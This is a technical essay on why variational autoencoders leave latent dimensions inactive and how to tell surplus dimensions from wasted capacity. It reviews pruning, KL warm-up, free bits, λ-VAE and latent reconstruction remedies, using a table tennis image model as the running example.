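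The partition networks in Sheriff and Pai's printed code are purely linear, so their units can't fail as units in many neural networks do, by outputting zero for every image, after which they receive no gradient and cannot recover. But if the partition networks kept their random starting weights, one of them could have been much weaker than the rest. The mixing layer could still compensate, but only slowly. If the weak network shrinks every input tenfold, the gradient that reaches the mixing layer is ten times smaller, and each resulting weight change has a tenth of the effect. With plain gradient descent, the partition's signal would therefore grow about a hundred times more slowly. By the time it became strong enough to be useful, the other partitions would have encoded the most useful directions, and there is little benefit in encoding them twice. An optimiser that rescales small gradients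 would shorten the delay but not remove it.

The shared layers in the printed code could have made inactive dimensions more common throughout the model. They tie the noise to the mean, so a small mean adds about ¾μ² to the KL penalty instead of ½μ². In the linear model, this keeps a dimension's inactive state stable until λ exceeds 1.5βσₓ². The effect is the same for every partition, so it can't explain why this particular one became inactive. But it could increase the total number of inactive dimensions, which would make an inactive partition more likely to occur by chance.

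Sheriff and Pai could check these explanations without new data. The KL terms of all 20 dimensions would show which row of the table applies. They could also train the model from several seeds. If the same partition becomes inactive every time, that would point to its size or its place in the architecture. If a different one becomes inactive in each run, they could compare how strongly each partition's network amplifies its inputs. A weak network is the likely cause if the inactive partition nearly always has the smallest amplification, and chance is more likely if inactivity and amplification are unrelated.

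## Do inactive dimensions mean wasted capacity?

Sheriff and Pai suspected that their inactive partition was wasted capacity, because the model failed to draw paddles while four of its twenty latent dimensions seemed to do nothing. But a VAE can also leave dimensions inactive because the others already encode everything in the images. The KL terms can look the same in both cases, so counting inactive dimensions isn't enough to distinguish them.

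### The case for pruning

Pictures of a white square that moves up, down, left and right vary in only two ways, however many pixels they have, so they form a two-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pictures. Designers seldom know the dimension of this surface for real photographs, so they tend to give a VAE more latent dimensions than they expect it to need. Dai and Wipf (2019) argue in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* that the best possible VAE uses exactly as many dimensions as the surface has and leaves the others at the prior.

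Write r for the number of dimensions of the surface, k for the number of active latent dimensions and P for the number of pixels. The decoder learns its noise variance σₓ², and the argument has four steps:

1. When the decoder learns σₓ², the reconstruction error includes the term (P/2) ln σₓ², which falls without limit as σₓ² approaches zero. The best solution therefore rebuilds every image perfectly.
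2. To rebuild images that precisely, the encoder has to shrink its own noise in every dimension it uses, in step with σₓ². Each active dimension then adds about ½ ln(1/σₓ²) to the KL term. At σₓ² = 0.0001, that is 4.6 nats.
3. The total loss is therefore about ½(P − k) ln σₓ² plus a constant. Since ln σₓ² is negative, every superfluous active dimension raises the loss.
4. With fewer than r active dimensions, some squared error E remains and adds E/(2σₓ²) to the loss. Even if E is only 0.01, this comes to 50 nats at σₓ² = 0.0001, far more than the 4.6 nats saved.

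The loss is therefore lowest at k = r. Under the linear rule from the previous section, the threshold for encoding a direction falls to zero as σₓ² does, so the model leaves a dimension inactive only when there is nothing left to encode.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The code has at least r dimensions.
- The surface can be stretched smoothly into flat r-dimensional space without tearing it.
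- The decoder learns σₓ² instead of keeping it fixed.
- The networks are flexible enough to rebuild the images, and training reaches the best solution.
- The training images stand in for an unlimited supply. Dai and Wipf warn that a very complex decoder could memorise a finite training set, in principle with a single latent dimension.

Dai and Wipf also tested whether the decoder uses the spare dimensions. In models trained on MNIST and CelebA, adding noise in a direction where the encoder's variance was near 1 made no appreciable difference to the image, but adding it where the variance was near 0 changed the image a great deal.

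Spare dimensions that hold only noise can even help the model generate new images. Dai and Wipf compared a VAE with a Wasserstein autoencoder, which in their version adds no noise to the code. Without noise, the codes of real images lie on a thin surface inside the 64-dimensional latent space, and random draws from the prior mostly miss it. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means better images.

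| Dataset | FID, VAE with learned σₓ² | FID, Wasserstein autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.5 | 115.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60.0 | 101.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7 | 80.9 |
| CelebA | 60.5 | 62.9 |

The gap is large only on the two simple datasets, which probably need far fewer than 64 dimensions. This fits Dai and Wipf's explanation, although they concede that tuning the Wasserstein autoencoder for each dataset might narrow the gap.

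Their argument about the number of active dimensions was informal. Zheng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, later proved that the best solution has exactly r active dimensions, under similar conditions. They also trained VAEs with 20 latent dimensions on artificial data of known dimensionality. With 20 or 30 observed variables and a true dimensionality of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, the number of active dimensions matched the true dimensionality every time. When they gave the model only five latent dimensions for data that needed six or more, it used all five.

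### How many dimensions do real images need?

Nobody knows the true number of dimensions for real images, but if the pruning argument is right, the number of active dimensions should rise at first and then level off as the code gets longer.

On MNIST, Clapham and colleagues found that ten-dimensional β-VAEs used every dimension, while a 128-dimensional one used only about 11. They conclude that surplus dimensions cause the split between active and inactive ones, so the split is not a fixed property of the dataset. They also saw some dimensions become informative early in training and inactive later, presumably because other dimensions had made them redundant.

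Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *ARD-VAE*, built a VAE to find the number of useful latent dimensions. The model gives each dimension its own prior variance and re-estimates these variances after each pass through the training images, using the codes of 10,000 training images. A useless dimension can match its prior whatever the variance is, and in practice the variance shrinks to a small value instead of staying at 1.

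After training, the researchers give each dimension a relevance score, which is its variance times the sum of the decoder's squared slopes over all pixels. To first order, this is the total squared change in the picture when the dimension moves by one standard deviation. They then rank the dimensions by score and keep the smallest group that accounts for 99% of the total. Unlike the rules in the section on inactive dimensions, this one takes the decoder into account.

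The number of dimensions kept levels off here too. The ARD-VAE kept 12 or 13 of 32 latent dimensions on MNIST, and 112 to 116 of 256 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In *Supplementary to the ARD-VAE*, Saha, Joshi and Whitaker report the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The model kept 152 of 256 dimensions, 163 of 512 and 161 of 1,024.

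But different models level off at different numbers, as the results for MNIST show:

| Model | Latent dimensions | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (Clapham and colleagues) | 10; 128 | 10; about 11 |
| VAE (Zheng and colleagues) | 5; 16; 32 | 5; 12; 13 |
| The same VAE, with correlated encoder noise | 32 | 8 |
| ARD-VAE, main network (Saha and colleagues) | 16; 32; 64 | 12.8; 12.6; 12.4 |
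| ARD-VAE, second network | 16; 32 | 8.0; 7.8 |
| ARD-VAE, third network | 16; 32 | 14.6; 15.6 |

The ARD-VAE's counts include decimals because they are averages over five runs. The count clearly depends on the network: on CIFAR-10, changing the network cut it from about 116 to 60. Saha and colleagues describe their method as insensitive to the choice of network, which is true in the sense that it trained successfully with all of them. The count probably also depends on β, which they chose separately for each dataset, from 0.05 on CIFAR-10 to 5 on dSprites, to reach the reconstruction error they wanted. The count therefore partly reflects how much detail they asked for.

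Artificial images provide a less clear check than they seem to. The ARD-VAE kept about six dimensions on both dSprites and 3DShapes, whether it started with 10 or 30, and Saha and colleagues take six as the true number for both. However, dSprites images vary in only five ways, counting horizontal and vertical position separately. Six latent dimensions may still be sensible, because rotation is circular and a continuous code needs two numbers to represent a circle without a jump.

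A dataset may not have a single true number of dimensions. Handwritten 1s, for example, probably vary in fewer ways than 8s. Zheng and colleagues tested this with artificial data in five classes that had one to five dimensions, and told the model which class each example came from. An ordinary decoder used four dimensions for every class, which was right for only one of them. After they added a layer that could switch dimensions on and off for each example, the model used the right number for all five.

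### Training can find the wrong number

Zheng and colleagues' theorem describes the best solution, but training may not reach it. In *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021) studied which solutions training does reach. For a linear VAE, they proved that some solutions with too many dimensions also drive the loss towards minus infinity, but that gradient descent is biased towards those with the right number. For this proof, they used a simplified loss and assumed that the weights stay bounded. In their experiments, the decoder's output always had the right dimensionality, although the encoder sometimes had slightly too many low-noise dimensions.

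Nonlinear VAEs often used too many dimensions. Koehler and colleagues tried two kinds of artificial data, one consisting of points on a sphere and the other of independent normal variables plus one extra variable that was an S-shaped function of the rest. In the table, each number of active dimensions is an average for one combination of data size and code length:

| Data | True dimensionality | Active dimensions |
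|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 | 3; 5 |
| Sphere | 4 | 5; 6 |
| Sphere | 6 | 7 |
| S-shaped function | 3 | 3; 3.6 |
| S-shaped function | 5 | 6; 6.3 |
| S-shaped function | 7 | 7.3; 8 |

The sphere is not a fair test of Dai and Wipf's argument, because it cannot be flattened without tearing. Its surface is two-dimensional, but no continuous encoder can give every point on it a different pair of numbers, so the model needs at least three active dimensions. That still leaves five active dimensions unexplained, and more than half of the points the model generated lay inside the sphere instead of on its surface. The S-shaped data can be flattened, so the extra dimensions there mean that training failed to find the best solution.

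These results do not contradict the proof by Zheng and colleagues. For the S-shaped data with seven true dimensions and 28 observed variables, the loss is about ½ × 21 × ln σₓ² with seven active dimensions and ½ × 20 × ln σₓ² with eight. At the same small σₓ², seven active dimensions give a lower loss. But if the model with seven has reached σₓ² = 0.0001, a model with eight can match its loss by reaching 0.00006 (ignoring the constants). If an extra dimension lets the fit improve a little faster, training is therefore unlikely to remove it.

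Koehler and colleagues also tried setting a fixed minimum for σₓ. The counts for the S-shaped data then matched the true numbers, and those for the spheres were 3, 3, 5, 5 and 7. These sphere counts are the smallest numbers of dimensions that a continuous encoder can use, though Koehler and colleagues treat them as a remaining error of one dimension.

All these errors are in the same direction, with too many active dimensions. They show that an active count can overestimate the dimensionality of the data, but they don't show a VAE switching off something it needs. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues does. They trained a VAE with 20 latent dimensions on data with ten true dimensions, changing only the starting value of σₓ²:

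| Starting value of ln σₓ² | Active dimensions | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 10 | −28.4 |
| −10 | 9 | −28.6 |
| 0 | 8 | −27.6 |
| 10 | 3 | −13.9 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.7 |

The last model had 19 inactive dimensions, although it needed at least nine of them. Its loss shows this, but someone who trained only that model would have had no other loss to compare it with.

Active dimensions can be wasteful too. An ordinary VAE draws the noise in each latent dimension independently. When Zheng and colleagues let the noise be correlated across dimensions, the 32-dimensional MNIST model used 8 dimensions instead of 13, yet its reconstruction error fell from 7.6 to 4.5 and its total loss also fell.

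### When something important is missing

Roy and colleagues argue from their 90-run comparison that β = 4 can switch off dimensions a model needs. On MPI3D, the β-VAE used 8 of its 10 dimensions and scored lower than the standard VAE on two measures of disentanglement, the mutual information gap and a similar score called SAP. The SAP score was 0.131 for the standard VAE and 0.076 for the β-VAE. Roy and colleagues reason that when a dataset has nearly as many factors as the model has dimensions, suppressing a few dimensions leaves too few for the factors.

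The numbers don't fit this explanation well. MPI3D has seven factors, so eight active dimensions should have been enough. SmallNORB has only five, the same number as dSprites, where β = 4 improved disentanglement. The SmallNORB results are also mixed, since DCI fell but the mutual information gap rose from 0.097 to 0.115.

A model can score lower on disentanglement without losing information. Both the mutual information gap and SAP measure how much better the best dimension is than the second best at predicting a factor. If a model splits the robot arm's angle evenly between two dimensions, both scores fall even though the code still contains the angle. Leeb and colleagues' β-VAE for the simpler version of MPI3D is a clearer case of lost information, because it had only two active dimensions for seven factors, which is almost certainly too few.

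Saha and colleagues give an even clearer example with MaskAAE, an earlier autoencoder that learns a mask to switch off latent dimensions. With its designers' network, it kept about 10 of 16 dimensions on MNIST and generated images as good as the ARD-VAE's, so the dimensions it switched off were surplus. With a different network on CIFAR-10, it kept about 4 of 128 and switched off dimensions it needed. They measured a squared error per pixel of 0.199 for this model, compared with 0.006 for the ARD-VAE.

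#### Why small objects lose

The table tennis images are a subtler case because the model rebuilt most of each picture well. If a paddle covers 20 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 in brightness, leaving it out adds at most 20 × 0.5² = 5 to the summed squared error. A contrast shift of 0.1 across a 64-by-64 picture adds 41, as calculated earlier.

The paddle's position also takes more information to describe than the picture's brightness. If half the pictures are 0.1 lighter than average and half are 0.1 darker, one yes-or-no answer, or 0.69 nats, removes an error of 41. If the paddle is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, specifying its position takes ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and removes an error of 5.

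| | Error if left out | Nats to specify it | Error removed per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 41 | 0.69 | 59 |
| Paddle | 5 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

With the summed squared error and β = 1, encoding the paddle's position reduces the reconstruction error by 5 but adds 6.9 to the KL term, so the loss is lowest when the model leaves the paddle out, as with the white ball in the previous section. Drawing the paddle in the wrong place leaves the original error of 5 and adds another 5 where the false paddle appears. When the position is uncertain, the model therefore has a lower error on average if it draws no paddle or only a faint smear.

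The result changes when σₓ² is small. At σₓ² = 0.01, leaving out the paddle adds 5/0.02 = 250 nats to the loss, while encoding it adds only 6.9. Dai and Wipf's argument assumes that σₓ² approaches zero, where encoding any visible detail lowers the loss. The argument therefore does not apply to a model that omits the paddles despite having spare dimensions, because that model is not at the optimum they describe.

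The relevance score used in the ARD-VAE has the same bias against small objects. Moving the paddle clear of its old position changes 40 pixels by 0.5 and so scores about 10. If the scores of all the dimensions total more than 1,000, a dimension that only moves the paddle contributes less than 1%, and the 99% rule could discard it as irrelevant. Discarded dimensions sometimes matter. When Saha and colleagues generated images using only the dimensions the rule kept, instead of all of them, FID rose from 21.9 to 22.2 on MNIST and from 107.9 to 121.2 on ImageNet, where the rule had discarded 104 of 256 dimensions.

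### Telling surplus from waste

Reconstruction errors are the most useful evidence. If a model has inactive dimensions but reconstructs held-out images well, those dimensions are probably surplus. If its errors follow a clear pattern, such as a paddle missing from image after image, the model is probably using its code inefficiently.

A model can have a low average error and still leave out an object. In the example above, a model that gets the contrast right but omits the paddle has a mean squared error of only 5/4,096, or about 0.001. A better measure is the share of the variation in each part of the picture that the model fails to reproduce, which is 5 out of 46, or 11%, for the whole picture and 100% for the paddle. To calculate the paddle's share, a researcher can mark the paddle in a few dozen held-out images, add up the squared errors inside the marked areas, and divide by the error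 from drawing the background there. If nobody knows what might be missing, subtracting each rebuilt picture from its original and looking at the differences will often reveal it.

Structured errors show that the output is missing information, but not that the inactive dimensions would have supplied it. The decoder may be too weak to draw a paddle, or the dimensions already in use may have had enough capacity to encode its position. Two retraining checks help separate these possibilities. One limits the model to the number of latent dimensions that were active before, and the other keeps the original number but lowers β.

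| Errors in the original model | With a shorter code | With a lower β | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear structure | No worse | More active dimensions, but little improvement on held-out images | The inactive dimensions were surplus |
| An object is missing | Still missing, otherwise no worse | The object appears and more dimensions become active | The loss put too little weight on the object, and usable capacity was idle |
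| An object is missing | Still missing, otherwise no worse | The object appears, but no more dimensions become active | The loss put too little weight on the object, but the active dimensions had room for it |
| An object is missing | Still missing, otherwise no worse | Still missing | The cause is probably the decoder, the data or the training |
| Either | Clearly worse | Not informative on its own | The longer code helped, even though part of it looked inactive |

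These comparisons should use the reconstruction error on held-out images, because total losses at different values of β are not comparable. Lowering β will usually reduce the error on the training images a little whatever the cause, so the researcher should check whether the missing object appears in the reconstructions rather than rely on a lower error. The researcher should also train each version with several random seeds.

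The case in the last row of the table occurs in the MNIST experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Their 32-dimensional VAE had a lower reconstruction error than their 16-dimensional one (7.5 versus 9.7), even though it had only 13 active dimensions and the smaller model had 12. A longer code may make training easier by offering more ways to arrange the same information. Some of the difference could also be chance, because Zheng and colleagues give only one result for each length. The ARD-VAE showed no benefit from a longer code on MNIST, where its FID stayed at about 22 with 16, 32 or 64 latent dimensions.

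For Sheriff and Pai's table tennis model, the missing paddles are good evidence that the latent code was used inefficiently, but weaker evidence that the idle partition in particular was wasted capacity. Two players and a ball need only six numbers for their positions, and the other five partitions contained 16. The model could therefore have had four surplus dimensions and also have been failing to encode the paddles. Training it with a 16-dimensional code would test whether the four dimensions were surplus, and lowering β would test whether it was failing to encode the paddles.

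## Can inactive dimensions be brought into use?

Several changes to training make more dimensions active, sometimes all of them. It is much less clear whether the extra dimensions give a researcher new control over the image, because most of the studies counted active dimensions without changing them one at a time and looking at the output. Pruning instead discards the inactive dimensions.

### Earlier remedies

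KL warm-up starts training with a small β and gradually raises it to 1. This gives the encoder time to put information into the code before the full penalty applies, so it can help when the encoder lags or training gets stuck. It can't help when a direction varies too little to be worth encoding, because warm-up doesn't change the final loss. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) showed that a suitable warm-up speeds up training in a linear VAE, but that collapse occurs once β passes a threshold. When He and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten epochs, 5.3 of 32 dimensions were active on Omniglot instead of 3, but none were active on either text dataset.

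Their own remedy, extra encoder updates, also leaves the final loss unchanged. With it, training took 2.2 times as long on Omniglot and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. On Yelp, 10 encoder updates per decoder update gave 3 active dimensions, while 30 gave 8.

Free bits, a method from Kingma and colleagues, counts max(f, KL) in the loss for each dimension, so lowering a dimension's KL below f nats doesn't reduce the loss. This suits directions that fall just short of being worth encoding. However, a dimension can have a KL of f nats without distinguishing any two images, like the constant dimension in the first section. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) is therefore too strong in describing free bits as a guarantee that no dimension switches off.

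Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with δ-VAEs*, made it impossible for the encoder to match the prior. For example, if the prior has a standard deviation of 1 but the encoder must always use 0.5, the KL term can't fall below 0.32 nats. Their main version gives each row of the image its own code. The prior expects neighbouring rows to have correlated codes, while the encoder draws them independently. With n rows and a correlation of r, the minimum for each dimension is

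½[(n − 2) ln(1 + r²) − ln(1 − r²)]

That is about 3.5 nats for 32 rows and r = 0.5. The method is meant for decoders that can do without the code, since a model that incurs a penalty for the code anyway loses less by using it. When Razavi and colleagues decoded one fixed code several times, the pictures shared their background colour and the structure of their objects but differed in detail. The code as a whole therefore affected the image, although this test can't show what any single dimension did. The researchers also had to train a second prior for generating images, because the codes no longer matched the original one.

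The alternatives, warm-up and free bits, were hard to use in the CIFAR-10 experiments. With warm-up, the KL term collapsed as its weight β approached 1, and free bits was sensitive to its settings.

### λ-VAE: less noise for the weakest dimensions

Demisse's λ-VAE changes the noise instead of the KL term. (This λ is an exponent, unrelated to the data variances written λ earlier.) Demisse sees the split between precise and noisy dimensions as both a cause and a symptom of collapse. If the pooled codes match the prior, a dimension with noise standard deviation σ carries about −ln σ nats, which is 0.69 at σ = 0.5 but only 0.11 at σ = 0.9. As σ rises, the decoder receives less signal, which weakens the pressure to keep σ small, so σ rises further.

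The correction is a change to the sampling step:

z = μ + σ^λ ε, with λ ≥ 1

The KL term still uses the original σ. If σ = 0.9 and λ = 5, the decoder receives noise of 0.59, but the KL penalty is the smaller one for noise of 0.9.

For a given response from the decoder, this multiplies the reconstruction error's gradient with respect to ln σ by λσ^(λ−1). At λ = 2 the factor is 1.8 for a dimension with σ = 0.9 and 0.4 for one with σ = 0.2, so training pushes noisy dimensions towards precision more strongly than it would without the correction, and precise ones less strongly. The correction has no effect at σ\* = λ^(−1/(λ−1)), or 0.5 when λ = 2, where the factor equals 1. The KL term still pushes σ upwards there, so σ\* is not strictly an equilibrium that attracts every dimension, as Demisse calls it. But on MNIST the σ values did gather in a narrow band around 0.4.

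Each dimension gets its own λ, chosen by weighing the extra information, (λ − 1)|ln σ|, against δ times the extra KL divergence from the prior. The best λ satisfies

|ln σ| = δ|ln σ|(1 − σ^(2λ)), so σ^λ = √(1 − 1/δ)

The right-hand side does not depend on the original σ, so the rule is roughly a cap on the noise. It reduces σ to √(1 − 1/δ) in dimensions where σ is higher and keeps λ = 1 in the rest. The cap is 0.40 at δ = 1.19 and 0.10 at δ = 1.01. The exception is a dimension with σ exactly 1, which the rule leaves unchanged because 1 to any power is 1.

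In the table, capacity is the upper limit on transmitted information, ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/noise²), summed over dimensions:

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Active, standard VAE | Active, λ-VAE | Capacity in nats, standard VAE | Capacity in nats, λ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 14 | 29 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| Omniglot | 30 | 17 | 30 | 25.6 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 339 | 512 | 628 | 1,760 |
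| CelebA | 1,024 | 985 | 1,024 | 2,198 | 3,646 |
| CIFAR-10, PixelCNN decoder | 512 | 134 | 512 | – | – |

Demisse also measured how strongly the decoder's log-likelihood responds to a small change in each dimension. The total roughly doubled, from 169 to 361 on CIFAR-10 and from 3,283 to 6,596 on CelebA. This is good evidence that the decoder relies more on the code. But a higher total doesn't mean that every newly active dimension has an effect, let alone a distinct one.

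The reported improvement in the loss on MNIST, from 97.2 to 78.4 nats, is harder to accept. A code's capacity can't exceed its KL term when both are calculated from the noise that the decoder actually receives, so the true KL term was at least 69.4 nats. A loss of 78.4 nats would then leave at most 9 nats for reconstruction errors across 784 pixels, which is implausibly little. The reported loss therefore probably calculates the KL term from σ instead of the actual noise, which makes the comparison with the standard VAE's loss unfair.

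Sample quality depends on δ. Demisse scored 256 Omniglot characters generated from the prior, where a higher score is better. The model with δ = 1.19 scored −1,776, the best of those compared, and had 29 active dimensions. At δ = 1.01, all 30 dimensions were active, but the score fell to −2,167.

Equalising the noise could also harm disentanglement, which Demisse didn't measure. In an ordinary VAE, differences in noise between dimensions somewhat favour encoding position and size separately. If every dimension has the same σ and receives the same noise, rotating the code to mix position and size leaves the loss unchanged. All the dimensions could then be active while each one changed several features of the image at once.

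### The latent reconstruction loss

Song, Kim and Lee (2025) introduce a definition of local posterior collapse in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*. A model has local posterior collapse if, for every image x, both the encoder's distribution and the true posterior lie within a distance ε(x) of the prior. The threshold ε(x) is largest on the training images and shrinks to zero far from them.

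The threshold ε(x) is meant to vary because some images need more information than others. But its definition gives it the same value on every training image, so on those images it works like the constant threshold it is meant to replace. ε(x) also describes the whole code and doesn't identify which dimensions are inactive.

The remedy itself is simpler. Training takes a code z, decodes it, encodes the resulting picture and penalises the difference:

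loss = reconstruction error + β × KL term + α‖μ(D(z)) − z‖²

Here μ(D(z)) is the mean code of the decoded image. If two codes give the same image, the encoder can't recover both, so a low penalty requires different codes to give different images. For each dimension that the decoder ignores, the encoder's best estimate is 0, which leaves an average squared error of about 1 and so adds about α to the loss. Song and colleagues raise α gradually from zero, because a model could otherwise learn to recover its codes before it learns to rebuild images.

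The penalty is a training version of Leeb and colleagues' latent response matrix, and it has the same weakness. The encoder has to detect the difference between two pictures, but a person doesn't have to be able to see it. Changing a few pixels by a thousandth could be enough.

The table compares the new loss at β = 1 with simply lowering β to 0.2. The weight α ends at 1, except on CelebA, where it ends at 0.8:

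| Dataset | Active, VAE | KL in nats, VAE | Active, new loss | KL in nats, new loss | Active, β = 0.2 | KL in nats, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16% | 8.7 | 66% | 14.9 | 38% | 23.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13% | 7.1 | 41% | 12.4 | 19% | 13.8 |
| Omniglot | 6% | 2.3 | 86% | 7.8 | 52% | 18.2 |
| CelebA | 47% | 40.9 | 100% | 63.9 | 99% | 85.5 |

The new loss activates more dimensions with a smaller KL term. On MNIST, it activated 100% of the dimensions only when combined with β = 0.1. The extra dimensions also each carry less information. On Omniglot, the average KL per active dimension fell to about a quarter of its earlier value.

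The study's mutual information estimates don't show how much information the codes gained. On CelebA, they lie between 3.84 and 3.99 nats for every model, although the KL terms range from 41 to 459, so the estimator had probably reached its maximum value.

Song and colleagues tested the output by adding noise to the whole code. On MNIST, noise turned the ordinary VAE's 7 into other digits, and they judged their own model's results better. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, they fine-tuned a large pre-trained VAE for 50,000 steps. With noise added, the ordinary version's faces barely changed, while the new version's varied more, which they also considered an improvement. They thus faulted the ordinary VAE for changing too much on MNIST and too little on FFHQ. Neither test shows what a single dimension does, and the study reports no FID or disentanglement scores.

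### Pruning with a learned variance

The ARD-VAE from the previous section accepts that some dimensions will be idle and tries to identify them reliably. Saha and colleagues express their uncertainty about each dimension's prior variance, v, with a gamma distribution over 1/v. They start with no preference for any value. After n sampled codes, the gamma distribution's two parameters are a = n/2 and b = ½Σz², and the new variance is

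v = b/a = (1/n)Σz²

This is just the average squared value of the dimension. The images used for this estimate are left out of the weight updates until the next estimate. With 10,000 of them, the resulting prior is close enough to a normal distribution that the KL term for one dimension is

½[(μ² + σ²)/v − ln(σ²/v) − 1]

The learned v is small in unneeded dimensions, but its size varies among them, and no obvious cut-off separates them from the useful ones. The relevance score therefore also uses the decoder's slopes. If four dimensions score 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first three account for 99.5% of the total, so the 99% rule discards the fourth.

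Saha and colleagues also ran the test that the λ-VAE and latent reconstruction studies lack. In their supplement, they varied each of the ten latent dimensions of a 3DShapes model from −3 to 3 of its own standard deviations. The six dimensions the rule kept each changed a different property, with almost no overlap, and the four it discarded changed nothing.

That model was better than most, with a mutual information gap of 0.84 compared with an average of 0.52 over five seeds. An ordinary VAE with exactly six dimensions averaged 0.13, but the ARD-VAE used β = 5, which may explain part of its advantage. On dSprites, the ARD-VAE had a slightly higher gap than the other methods but scored lower than the β-TCVAE on a second measure.

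Discarding dimensions made generated images slightly worse on CIFAR-10, where FID rose from 85.1 to 87.6, and much more so on ImageNet, as described earlier. Starting with too short a code was worse. On CIFAR-10, a model with 64 dimensions instead of 128 kept 60 of them, and its FID rose to 104. On ImageNet, a 128-dimensional model discarded 27 dimensions, but a 256-dimensional model kept 152. A few inactive dimensions therefore don't prove that the code was long enough.

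### Choosing a remedy

An active dimension carries a signal, but it may duplicate another dimension or change the image too little to notice. The choice of remedy should therefore start with what is wrong with the images, not with how many dimensions are active.

Pruning idle dimensions is appropriate when the model rebuilds held-out images well, including their small objects, and interventions on those dimensions change nothing. One way to check the effect is to fix the dimensions at their average values, decode a few hundred held-out images, and compare the errors before and after, both over the whole picture and inside the small objects. The 99% rule alone is not enough, because it can discard a dimension whose only effect is to move a paddle.

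If the pictures are poor, warm-up or extra encoder updates are worth trying first, since neither changes the final loss. If detail is missing across the whole picture, it makes sense to lower β in small steps. In experiments by He and colleagues on Omniglot, β = 0.8 raised the number of active dimensions from 3 to 13 and slightly improved the loss on held-out images, from 89.41 to 89.15 nats. At β = 0.2 all 32 dimensions were active, but the loss was 105.96, so choosing the model with the most active dimensions would have been a mistake.

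If the model draws most of the scene well but omits something small, changing the reconstruction error is a better fix than lowering β. In the earlier paddle example, encoding the position took 6.9 nats and removed an error of 5. Lowering β below about 0.72 would make the paddle worth encoding, but it would also reduce the penalty for encoding every other detail. Doubling the weight on the paddle's pixel errors raises the benefit to 10 without changing the error on the rest of the image. This requires locating the paddle in each training image, either from hand-drawn marks or from the difference between each image and the average image for its game.

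Very large weights on the paddle's pixels are counterproductive. If the paddle covers 20 of 4,096 pixels and could be anywhere, each pixel belongs to it about 0.5% of the time. With a weight of 200, a model that doesn't encode the position minimizes its loss by drawing a half-strength paddle everywhere. Even with a sensible weight, training may not reach the better solution in small steps, so starting with a lower β and raising it later can help.

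After any retraining, the intervention test has to be repeated in full. Dimension numbers don't correspond between training runs, and dimensions that were already active may have changed roles as new ones became active. The ranges and noise baselines also need recalculating. In a λ-VAE, for example, the baseline should use the noise that the decoder receives, σ^λ, because using σ would make it far too large.

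None of these remedies accounts for how the dimensions are grouped into partitions. If Sheriff and Pai retrained their table tennis model and all four dimensions of the idle partition became active, the paddle's position could still be encoded in another partition or spread over several. Swapping each partition between images that differ only in the paddle's position would show which partitions encode it.
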